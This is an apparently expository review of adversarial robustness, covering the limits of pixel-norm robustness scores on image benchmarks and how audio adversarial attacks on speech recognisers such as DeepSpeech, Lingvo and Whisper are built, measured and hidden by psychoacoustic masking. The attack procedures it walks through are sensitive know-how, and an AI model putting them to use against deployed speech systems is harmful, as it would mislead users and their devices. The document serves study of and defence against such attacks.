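A change of 0.87 is about 222 steps, nearly 28 times the limit of 8. SSIM does no better, with a score of only 0.36 out of 1 for the horse and its rotated copy.

People can also recognise objects when the changes to an image are obvious. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which six people sorted images overlaid with geometric patterns into ten categories. The patterns were among the most effective attacks on some of the models, but people's average accuracy was over 93% at every level of difficulty.

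Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's MNIST network, the strongest known defence at a limit of 0.3. They altered only the background, at least a couple of pixels away from each digit's strokes, but by any amount. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified every one. Drawing a random straight line across a digit also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

### What a robust accuracy score measures

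A robust accuracy score measures only how well a model withstood the attacks used in the test. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for every model so that the scores are comparable. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them more carefully.

A 2024 attack seemed to reduce the accuracy of a defence Fort had helped devise to almost zero. Fort found that each round of the attack mistakenly clipped the perturbation relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. After 20 rounds, a pixel value could have moved by 160/255, although the limit was 8/255. When Fort enforced the limit correctly, a stronger version of the defence kept just over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

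Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks that have no defence. The averages for the pixel limit are:

| Images | Pixel limit | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The newest models on that list date from 2024. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, a large network called Swin-L classified 79.7% correctly when they were unaltered and 62.3% with a pixel limit of 4/255.

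Images that people would no longer give the original label can explain only part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's network failed on 2,629 images, and removing all 727 that had this problem raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. People could still name the objects in the other 1,902, at least by the researchers' standard, so those failures can't be blamed on the pixel limit.

The score also doesn't show whether a model separates categories the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet networks, including Swin-L, adversarially trained at 4/255. Their program searched for images that one network confidently placed in one category, such as "lion", and another network placed in a different one, such as "golden retriever". It adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so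 the pictures were new rather than slightly altered photographs. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 images.

The two networks used to make each image always gave opposite answers, and each viewer had to pick one of those answers, so the networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. People were far from guessing, since the majority choice of other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

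A fairer comparison used 17 other RobustBench models that weren't used to make the images. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore usually agree with people about these images, but Reznik and colleagues found a gap that disagreement among people doesn't explain.

### Whether training under the limit helps against other changes

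A model that withstands every change up to 8/255 in the infinity norm also withstands every change with a 2-norm up to 8/255, because the largest entry of a perturbation can never exceed its 2-norm. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) state the general rule for all the usual norms in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. The guarantee is of little practical use, because 8/255 is about 0.03, while RobustBench sets its 2-norm limit for CIFAR-10 at 0.5, about 16 times as high.

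Beyond that, researchers have to test each combination. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, each with one kind of attack, then tested every network against 32 attacks of five kinds. Three kinds limited the change by its infinity norm, 2-norm and 1-norm, respectively. The fourth changed the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store an image, and the fifth bent the picture smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched.

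Training on 2-norm attacks worked slightly better overall than training under the pixel limit. It gave slightly lower accuracy against pixel-limited attacks but higher accuracy against the other four kinds, and this held over a wide range of limits. Training on strong bending attacks helped against strong bending but reduced accuracy against the other kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of change doesn't always imply robustness to another and sometimes harms it.

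*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between norms for ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Sharif and colleagues report that the best defences against norm-limited attacks failed against rotations and shifts.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image so much that people can no longer recognise the object, while the model's answer stays the same. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent this, even in a network with 45% robust accuracy. Most of the evidence that people can't recognise the object comes from tests on other networks, because the pilot study had only five participants.

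### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely have any reason to keep to a limit like 8/255. Many papers cite the danger that someone might subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either would work on any classifier, in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to deal with fallen and missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks signs over.

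An attacker may not need to alter an image at all, and can instead submit ordinary images until the model makes a mistake. Robust models are often easier to mislead in this way because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an error rate of 6.4% on these images, almost 13 times the 0.5% of the best ordinary network that Bunzel lists.

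Borji makes a related point about systems that process millions of images. These systems are usually built so that nobody has to look at the images, and whether a change is imperceptible matters only if somebody looks.

The standard reply, given by Carlini and colleagues, is that a model that fails this narrow test will also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Göpfert and colleagues argue similarly, treating robustness under a norm as a bound on robustness in terms of human perception. If a model gets 47% of images wrong within a limit of 8/255, it will get at least that many wrong against an attacker who may make any unnoticeable change. This holds only if people really can't notice the perturbations within the limit. If the attacker only has to preserve the label, the same reasoning applies after removing the images whose labels have changed.

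This reply justifies using the test to find weak models, but it gives no reason to trust a model that passes. Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to papers that treat a higher score as evidence of better security. They recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-limited attacks as a toy problem, hoping its solution would also work elsewhere. In their view this hasn't happened, because the best defences train models on attacks that fit the test's own definition.

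Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, partly disagrees with the others and explains why in a separate subsection. He argues that security depends on a model's error rate on ordinary images and also on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in most undefended models with a single step, which makes that weakness far more useful to an attacker than a rare mistake on an odd photograph. Goodfellow also defends research on small perturbations as basic science about how networks behave.

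On this view, the choice between an ordinary model and a robust one depends on how often attackers appear. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a model trained by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, is worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from an attacker. The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 give a similar answer. Suppose the ordinary network gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and no attacked ones, while the robust model gets 93.6% and 75.28%. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

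75.28q > 5.9(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 7.3%. This calculation assumes that every attacker stays within 8/255. Attackers who rotate the image or cover part of the object would make the robust model's advantage smaller, and the share of attacks needed to justify it would rise.

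## The decibel limit in audio: definition, arithmetic and search

In their 2018 attack on speech transcription, Carlini and Wagner followed image researchers in using the infinity norm, but expressed it in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording.

### The formula

Carlini and Wagner define the level of a recording x, and the distortion that a perturbation δ adds to it, as

dB(x) = maxᵢ 20·log₁₀(xᵢ)

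dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

As printed, the first line doesn't work for negative samples, which make up about half of a typical recording, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. It works if xᵢ stands for the sample's absolute value, |xᵢ|, which is how Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the formula in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

The largest logarithm belongs to the largest absolute value, so dB(x) depends only on the recording's peak. Subtracting two logarithms is the same as dividing the numbers inside them, which gives

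dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞).

For any one recording, ‖x‖∞ is fixed, so the decibel figure ranks perturbations in the same order as the infinity norm. But while a pixel limit of 8/255 allows the same change in every image, a limit of −31 dB allows larger changes in louder recordings. Each sample may change by up to 282 units in a recording that peaks at 10,000, but by only 56 in one that peaks at 2,000.

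The figure is negative when the perturbation's peak is below the recording's, and a more negative figure means a lower peak. Some descriptions drop the minus sign. For instance, Carlini and Wagner's web page of sample recordings labels them as having 50, 35 and 20 dB of distortion, and the 20 dB set has the strongest perturbations.

### Converting decibels to amplitudes

A perturbation at d decibels relative to the recording has a peak 10^(d/20) times the recording's peak. For −31 dB, this ratio is 10^(−1.55), or about 0.028. Every drop of 20 dB divides the perturbation's peak by ten, and every drop of 6 dB roughly halves it.

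| Distortion | Share of the recording's peak | Largest change if the recording peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −15 dB | 17.8% | 1,778 |
| −20 dB | 10% | 1,000 |
| −31 dB | 2.8% | 282 |
| −38 dB | 1.3% | 126 |
| −45 dB | 0.56% | 56 |

In Carlini and Wagner's main experiment, the average perturbation was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. The two ends of that interval differ by a factor of almost 32 in relative amplitude, which is easy to overlook on a logarithmic scale.

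The usual pixel limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255 of the range from black to white, converts to 20·log₁₀(8/255), or about −30 dB, which is close to the audio average of −31 dB. The match depends partly on the reference point. Audio samples swing both ways from zero, and the formula measures the peak from zero. If pixels were measured the same way from mid-grey, black and white would each be 127.5 steps away, and a change of 8 steps would be about −24 dB. The two limits also come from different procedures, since researchers set 8/255 in advance as a cap, while −31 dB is the average result of a search for quiet perturbations.

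### Different sounds with the same score

Because the formula uses only two peaks, very different perturbations can get the same score. For example, a five-second recording might have 80,000 samples and a peak of 10,000. One perturbation changes a single sample by 282, making a tiny click. Another moves every sample up or down by 282, making a hiss that lasts all five seconds. Both score −31 dB, although the hiss has 80,000 times as much energy (the sum of the squared samples).

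The score can also change when the perturbation doesn't. Suppose somebody speaks quietly, with a peak of 3,000, and the perturbation peaks at 300. The distortion is −20 dB. If the speaker also knocks the microphone and the knock peaks at 30,000, the distortion falls to −40 dB, which is ten times smaller in amplitude, even though the perturbation under the words is as strong as before.

When the limit is fixed, the knock helps the attacker by allowing larger changes. At −20 dB, the largest allowed change rises from 300 to 3,000, which equals the peak of the speech. The attacker may make changes that large anywhere in the recording, including in the pauses.

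### Signal-to-noise ratio and sound pressure level

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the total energy of two sounds instead of their peaks. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define it with the 2-norm:

SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Here the recording is on top, so the number is usually positive and a higher figure means a weaker perturbation.

The SNR distinguishes the click from the hiss. If the five-second recording has a root mean square (the square root of the average squared sample) of 1,600, the SNR is about 15 dB for the hiss and about 64 dB for the click. The knock also has much less effect. If the quiet speech has a root mean square of 500, and the knock lasts a hundredth of a second with a root mean square of 10,000, the knock raises the SNR by less than 3 dB instead of 20 dB.

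The SNR doesn't depend on how the perturbation's energy is spread over time. Five seconds of hiss at plus or minus 100 has the same energy as a tenth of a second at plus or minus 707, and therefore the same SNR. Under the peak formula, the two differ by 17 dB.

A peak distortion of −31 dB is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB. Speech has peaks several times higher than its typical sample, while the hiss above stays at its peak all the time, so its SNR is only 15 dB. A more irregular perturbation with the same peak, but a typical sample only a quarter as large as the hiss's, would have an SNR of about 27 dB.

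Percentages can also confuse readers, because the same decibel ratio gives a much smaller percentage for energy than for amplitude. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports an average SNR of 18.72 dB on one dataset and describes it as less than 2% distortion. The perturbation does have only 1.3% of the recording's energy, but its typical amplitude is 11.6% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner write that their altered recordings are over 99.9% similar to the originals. They don't explain the figure, but it is consistent with squaring the peak amplitude ratio at −31 dB, which gives 0.08%.

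Sound pressure level measures pressure in the air, in decibels above a fixed reference of 20 micropascals, roughly the pressure of the faintest sound a person can hear. A file has no sound pressure level until somebody plays it. Turning up the volume raises the level of the speech and the perturbation by the same number of decibels, so the peak distortion and the SNR stay the same.

Carlini and Wagner describe −31 dB as roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Such comparisons normally use sound pressure levels averaged over time, so they are closer to the SNR than to a ratio of peaks. For the constant hiss in the example, the comparison would understate the noise by about 16 dB.

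### Turning a target sentence into a loss

DeepSpeech gives a set of probabilities for each fiftieth of a second of audio, called a frame. The set has one probability for each letter, one for a space, and one for a "blank" symbol that stands for no letter. DeepSpeech has no score for each sentence comparable to an image classifier's score for each category.

To read the result, the program merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. Many sequences of symbols therefore produce the same text, which accounts for speakers saying a letter early or late and holding it for any length of time. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

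For example, suppose there are two frames and two symbols, "a" and the blank. In each frame, "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has probability 0.6.

| First frame | Second frame | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 0.16 |
| a | blank | a | 0.24 |
| blank | a | a | 0.24 |
| blank | blank | (nothing) | 0.36 |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.64, so its CTC loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. A sentence of normal length has too many sequences to list, but a standard algorithm computes their total probability efficiently.

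In this example, the text also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame. Here that is the blank in both frames, so the result is empty. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that produce each one, so it can find that "a" is more likely overall.

The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each audio sample. The calculation runs backwards through the network and then through a preprocessing step that converts each frame into a description of its frequencies. Researchers who had earlier made hidden voice commands found this step difficult and built their sounds one frame at a time, while Carlini and Wagner adjusted the whole recording at once.

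### Lowering the ceiling

To find a quiet perturbation for a target text t, Carlini and Wagner solve a series of problems of this form:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·ℓ(x + δ, t), with dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term penalises the squared size of the perturbation, ℓ is the CTC loss, and c sets the balance between them. The ceiling τ starts high enough for the problem to be fairly easy. The squared-size penalty acts on every sample, which avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner had met on images when they minimised only the largest change. In outline:

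```
cap = a large starting value
repeat up to 5,000 times:
    take a gradient step to reduce ‖δ‖₂² + c·loss
    clip every sample of δ to between −cap and cap
    if the program transcribes x + δ as the target:
        save δ
        lower the cap
return the last saved δ
```

The paper doesn't say how far to lower the ceiling each time. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021), a study of how to detect attacked recordings, multiplies it by 0.8 after each success, a drop of about 1.9 dB. It also reports that the public code for the 2018 attack leaves out the squared-size penalty by default, so only the falling ceiling keeps the perturbation small.

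### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and chose ten wrong sentences at random as targets for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly. The attack succeeded on every pair, with an average distortion of −31 dB. In one posted example, DeepSpeech transcribes an altered recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" as "okay google, browse to evil.com".

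Each extra character in the target sentence raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB, so 40 more characters would add about 4 dB. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but the card could process ten at once, which cut the time to a few minutes per example.

The researchers then designed a better loss. The CTC loss keeps making every letter more certain, even letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the program already hears "ABCX", the attack needs to change only the last letter, but the CTC loss also pushes the "A" to sound more like an "A". The new loss for each frame is

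max(0, highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol),

which falls to zero as soon as the wanted symbol is ahead. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would penalise success.) Each frame also gets its own weight, because some letters are harder to produce than others.

The new loss requires a symbol to be specified for each frame. The attack therefore runs first with the CTC loss, keeps the resulting sequence of symbols, and then searches for a quieter perturbation that produces the same sequence. This lowered the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the perturbation's peak amplitude. But success is guaranteed only with greedy decoding. With beam search, which adds up the probabilities of many sequences, the transcription was often closer to the target than to the original sentence without matching the target exactly.

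The table gives the averages for this and other tasks in the paper.

| Task | Distortion | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a random wrong sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with the better loss and greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second, the maximum | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | below 0.56% |

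The music attack also needed more computation, with 20,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner suggest that longer recordings are easier to attack partly because silence is easy to produce. The attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the others, while a short recording may not contain the sounds needed.

Faint random noise or MP3 compression was enough to make these perturbations fail. Perturbations made to survive noise had peaks about 10 dB higher, or about 3 times as large, and those made to survive MP3 compression had peaks about 15 dB higher, or about 6 times as large. None of the examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

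### What carries over from images

For a single recording x, a decibel limit of τ caps the change to every sample at ε = ‖x‖∞·10^(τ/20), which a program needs to compute only once. The permitted recordings form a box, as the permitted images do under the pixel limit, so clipping still gives the nearest permitted perturbation and gradient sign steps still work.

A single sign step, however, can't produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner started from an original recording and compared the CTC loss in the direction of the gradient's sign with the loss in the direction of a known adversarial example. The loss fell faster at first in the gradient sign direction but soon levelled off, while in the other direction it kept falling until it was below 10, where the transcription matched the chosen sentence. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the network's many repeated layers, which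 make the loss far from linear. A single step could still cause transcription errors if the attack doesn't require a particular sentence.

The contrast they draw between sound and images is weaker than it appears. In their 2016 tests, single-step attacks with random targets succeeded on only 2% of ImageNet images. A target sentence is also much harder to achieve than a target category, because every letter has to be right.

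The number of steps also makes it slow to train speech models on attacked recordings. Common Voice had about 400,000 English recordings in 2019. At six minutes per recording, running the targeted attack once on each would take more than four years on a single graphics card of the kind used in 2018. Untargeted attacks need less computation. Olivier and Raj needed 200 steps and two minutes per recording to attack a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on a newer card.

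The box helps least with proofs of robustness. The verifier by Ryou and colleagues starts with an interval for every sample, but must then carry these intervals through squares, logarithms and a recurrent network. Because the network reuses its earlier results at each time step, errors in the bounds build up. For a small classifier of spoken digits at −80 dB, the verifier proved robustness for 70% of recordings when it used carefully fitted bounds in the preprocessing, but for only 20% when it used plain intervals there.

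Progress since then has been slow. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a newer verifier on a classifier of 35 spoken words. It proved robustness for 46% of recordings at −100 dB, compared with 44% for the best earlier tool. Both tools proved robustness for 14% at −90 dB and 3% at −80 dB. Spoken digits were easier to verify, with 72% proved robust at −80 dB.

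At a limit of −80 dB, the largest allowed change is almost 300 times smaller than at −31 dB, the average for attacks on DeepSpeech. Some of these proofs cover changes too small for an ordinary file to store. In a 16-bit recording that reaches full scale, −100 dB is only a third of one unit, so rounding to whole numbers would restore the original. At −80 dB, the largest allowed change is about three units in such a recording and one unit in a recording that peaks at 10,000.

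### Limits in sample units

A decibel limit doesn't work well for a single perturbation added to many recordings, because the perturbation's relative decibel level changes with each recording's peak. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) therefore set the cap in raw sample units and reported the average decibel level afterwards. They built each perturbation from 5,000 recordings with gradient sign steps and clipping, then tested it on other recordings. They counted an attack on DeepSpeech as successful if the character edit distance between the original and new transcriptions was more than half the length of the original.

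| Cap in sample units | Average distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88% |

Doubling the cap adds 6 dB, as expected from the formula. The averages also show how loud the recordings were. A cap of 100 gives −41.9 dB for a recording that peaks at about 12,400, but −26 dB for a quieter one that peaks at 2,000.

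Hussain and colleagues used a cap of 400 for this attack and higher caps of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 for attacks that also had to get past their detector. They call a change of 500 "fairly perceptible". They also write that Carlini and Wagner used a maximum of 100, but the 2018 paper doesn't give that number and its results don't fit it. On the same 100 recordings, a cap of 500 averages −29.4 dB, so the 2018 average of −31 dB corresponds to more than 400 units.

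The figure of 100 may come from later runs of the attack. When Hussain and colleagues ran their version on DeepSpeech without the detector, it succeeded every time with an average peak of 81 units, or −45.3 dB, which is 14 dB lower than the 2018 average. They used only four target phrases and a somewhat different program, and they don't explain the lower figure. Average distortion evidently depends on the details of the search as well as the model.

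Other researchers scale samples to run from −1 to 1 and set the cap on that scale. For their untargeted attacks on Whisper, Olivier and Raj used caps of 0.005 and 0.0015, or about 164 and 49 units in a 16-bit file, and report average SNRs of 38 and 49 dB. Most samples probably moved by far less than the cap. If every sample had moved by the full 0.005, an SNR of 38 dB would mean that a typical speech sample was about 40% of full scale, which is much louder than in most recordings.

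For targeted attacks, Olivier and Raj adapted the 2018 search, starting at a cap of 0.1 and multiplying it by 0.7 up to eight times. They gave the first word fragment extra weight in the loss because it was hard to change in Whisper's output. An attack took about 25 minutes on the medium-sized model. The attacks produced the target sentence for 53% to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. The largest version needed the strongest perturbations, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB.

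### Competing formulas

Papers that report distortion in decibels don't always compute the same quantity. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues used the 2018 attack as a baseline but measured distortion as 10 times the logarithm of a ratio of intensities. Using 10 instead of 20 doesn't by itself change the result, because intensity is proportional to the square of amplitude. But intensity normally means an average over time, so their formula is closer to the SNR with the sign reversed.

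Their own attack adds a quieter copy of the recording played backwards. A reversed recording has the same peak and the same energy as the original, so a copy turned down by 15 dB measures −15 dB by either formula. For most other perturbations, the two formulas give different results.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, found that earlier work used several measures. Three papers on speech recognition used the peak formula, while others used the SNR or sound pressure level. One attack on spoken commands changed only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which allows a change of up to 255 units however quiet the recording is. Vadillo and Santana consider the peak formula more representative of sound than such fixed caps, but still not reliable.

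*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* proposes a replacement for the peak formula, and its companion page scores sample recordings by both measures. One recording scores −32 dB by the peak formula and −7 dB by the proposed measure. Another scores −35 dB and −8 dB, while a third scores −30 dB and −13 dB, so the third is more distorted than the second by the peak formula but less distorted by the proposed measure.

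### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

The SNR is now a common choice for attacks on speech systems. *CommanderSong* (2018), which hid voice commands in songs, used it in the same month that the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech appeared, so the SNR isn't a recent replacement for the peak formula. *TransferBreaker* (2026) holds attacks on speech recognition to an SNR of 27 dB, at which the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's energy and 4.5% of its typical amplitude. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) uses 20 dB, at which the perturbation has 10% of the speech's typical amplitude.

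Some papers also report scores from programs that predict how good or intelligible speech will sound. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), which attacks programs that remove background noise, reports POLQA for quality and ESTOI for intelligibility alongside the SNR. *TransferBreaker* reports the older measures PESQ and STOI.

Some attacks still use the infinity norm as a fixed cap, particularly attacks on models that combine sound with language or video. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that take sound, images and text. It clips a ten-second perturbation to the cap after every gradient step and repeats the perturbation if the recording is longer. The program then divides the combined sound by its peak so that it fits between −1 and 1. This keeps the ratio between the perturbation and the recording but changes the perturbation's absolute size.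 With a cap of 0.005, for example, a recording that peaked at 0.1 would be amplified about ten times, and so would the perturbation.

*SARSteer* (2025) uses a cap of 0.005 and describes its tests as following the standard setup for audio. The paper presents a defence that makes audio-language models more likely to refuse harmful spoken requests. Without the defence, one model complied with 51.6% of the requests when the audio was unaltered, 27.2% when it contained random noise, and 24.4% when it contained a perturbation made by projected gradient descent. Because the perturbation lowered compliance, this test is weak evidence about the worst perturbation within the cap.

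Lin and colleagues still use the 2018 peak formula in proofs of robustness, stating their limits in decibels relative to the recording's peak. Comparing a limit of −80 dB in their results with an SNR of 27 dB in an attack paper requires knowing how the samples of both the recording and the perturbation vary around their typical size.

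## Whether listeners hear changes within the decibel limit

The decibel limit lets an attacker make a change of the same size at any moment and frequency. Listeners will notice some of these changes at once but won't hear others. The reasons are fairly well understood, because MP3 compression works by discarding sounds people can't hear.

### What a single peak leaves out

People hear some frequencies much better than others. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a standard formula for the faintest tone that a person can hear in a silent room. With f as the frequency in thousands of hertz (cycles per second), the level in decibels is

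3.64·f^(−0.8) − 6.5·e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001·f⁴.

The hearing threshold is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. A tone at 100 Hz therefore needs about 25 times the amplitude of one at 3,300 Hz to be heard. The peak formula gives the two tones the same score if their amplitudes are equal.

A loud sound also hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. The masking threshold is the level below which sounds are hidden at each frequency and moment. By the formulas that Qin and colleagues use, a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB hides other sounds up to about 72 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB at 1,170 Hz and 45 dB at 850 Hz. A second tone at 50 dB would be inaudible at 1,170 Hz but audible at 850 Hz, because masking extends further up in frequency than down.

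A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds that follow it, because hearing takes time to recover. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, put the recovery time at up to a few hundred milliseconds. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that comes just before it, though this effect is much weaker.

A vowel can hide a steady hiss, but a pause hides almost nothing once the effect of the last word has faded, so the same hiss can become audible there. The decibel limit allows the same change in both places. The attack in *TransferBreaker* spreads its noise almost evenly over time. The resulting audio scored 3.0 on PESQ, a program that predicts speech quality on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. *TransferBreaker* attributes the loss of quality mainly to noise in the silent intervals between words, and acknowledges that this noise may be faintly audible.

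### Hiding a perturbation beneath the speech

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the thresholds from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. Their program calculates how far the perturbation is below the threshold at each frequency and moment, and takes larger steps where the gap is larger. A separate setting lets the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels.

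Hiding the perturbation made the attack harder. The word error rate here is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the attacker's target sentence. It averaged 1.43% without thresholds and 64.29% with thresholds and an allowance of 20 dB. Fitting the timing of the target sentence to the recording lowered the rate to 36.43%.

In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones. None of them recognised any speech when they heard the perturbation by itself. Listeners still wrote down the original sentence, so the attack met the looser of the two standards for a small change.

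Using hearing thresholds to hide the changes worked less well by the stricter standard that listeners notice nothing. Schönherr and colleagues had 30 people rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 while comparing each version with the original, and kept the ratings of 27. Attacks that used the thresholds scored significantly higher than attacks that didn't, but listeners normally rated the originals higher still. The attacks that used the thresholds often scored above 80 in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong.

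### The masking method step by step

Qin and colleagues, who included Carlini and Goodfellow, attacked Lingvo, a speech recognition system built from a single neural network. Their program calculates a masking threshold once for each recording:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. This is the short-time spectrum. It then shifts the levels so that the loudest comes to 96 dB.
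2. It picks out the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest in their own narrow band of frequencies.
3. For each masker, it calculates how far the threshold rises at nearby frequencies, as in the example of the 1,000 Hz tone. It treats every masker as a pure tone. Noisy sounds mask more than pure tones do, so this errs on the side of a low threshold.
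4. It adds the energies of these separate thresholds to that of the threshold in silence, which gives one masking threshold for every frequency in every window.

The 96 dB in the first step is an assumption about the playback volume. A listener who turns the volume up far enough could hear sounds that the program classified as too faint to hear.

The attack then penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold. If p is the perturbation's level at one frequency and θ is the threshold there, the penalty is

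max(0, p − θ),

averaged over all frequencies. Suppose the threshold is 60 dB at one frequency and 20 dB at another, and the perturbation reaches 58 dB and 25 dB. The first costs nothing, although it is much the louder of the two, and the second costs 5. Carlini and Wagner had used a penalty of the same form on images, but with one threshold for every pixel value.

The search has two stages, because Qin and colleagues found it hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold directly. The first stage runs for 1,000 steps. It starts with a cap of 2,000 units on the perturbation's samples and gradually lowers it, much as the 2018 attack did. The second stage continues from that result for another 4,000 steps, with the masking penalty. The weight on the penalty goes up while the attack is succeeding and down while it is failing.

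The second stage has no peak limit. The perturbation can grow wherever the speech is loud enough to cover it, so it may end up larger in decibels than after the first stage yet harder to hear. Hussain and colleagues list a maximum of 400 units for this attack. That figure may come from another version in the same paper, which raises an existing cap by 300 or 400 units.

The program may leave some audible noise because it compares energies instead of decibels, which keeps the calculation stable. Exceeding a 60 dB threshold by 3 dB is then penalized 10,000 times as heavily as exceeding a 20 dB threshold by 3 dB. The search therefore puts little weight on reducing faint noise in the quieter parts of a recording, where other sound masks it least.

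### Three listening experiments

The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings. Qin and colleagues picked 100 of them for listening tests and attacked the same recordings with the 2018 method for comparison. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, asked them to wear headphones, and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person did 20 tasks, all of the same kind, and could replay the clips.

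| Answer | Clean clip | 2018 method | Masking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains some background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The clean clip of the two sounds more natural | – | 82% | 66% |
| The clip is identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

In the first experiment, people heard one clip at a time. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so by this test the masked clips sounded no noisier than untouched ones. Qin and colleagues consider this setup the closest to a real attack, where the listener has no original to compare with.

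In the second experiment, listeners had to choose between two clips, so if they heard no difference, they would have picked the clean one half the time. Listeners picked the clean clip over the masked one 66% of the time. They preferred the masked clip to one made by the 2018 method 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred a clean clip to one made by the 2018 method.

The results of the three experiments are easier to compare after correcting for guesses and false alarms. If people who notice nothing answer as they would for a clean clip, or pick at random when choosing between two, then listeners noticed the 2018 perturbations in 58%, 64% and 72% of cases, and the masked ones in 5%, 32% and 11%. The forced choice probably gives the highest figure for masked clips, 32%, because people can act on a faint impression that wouldn't lead them to call two clips different.

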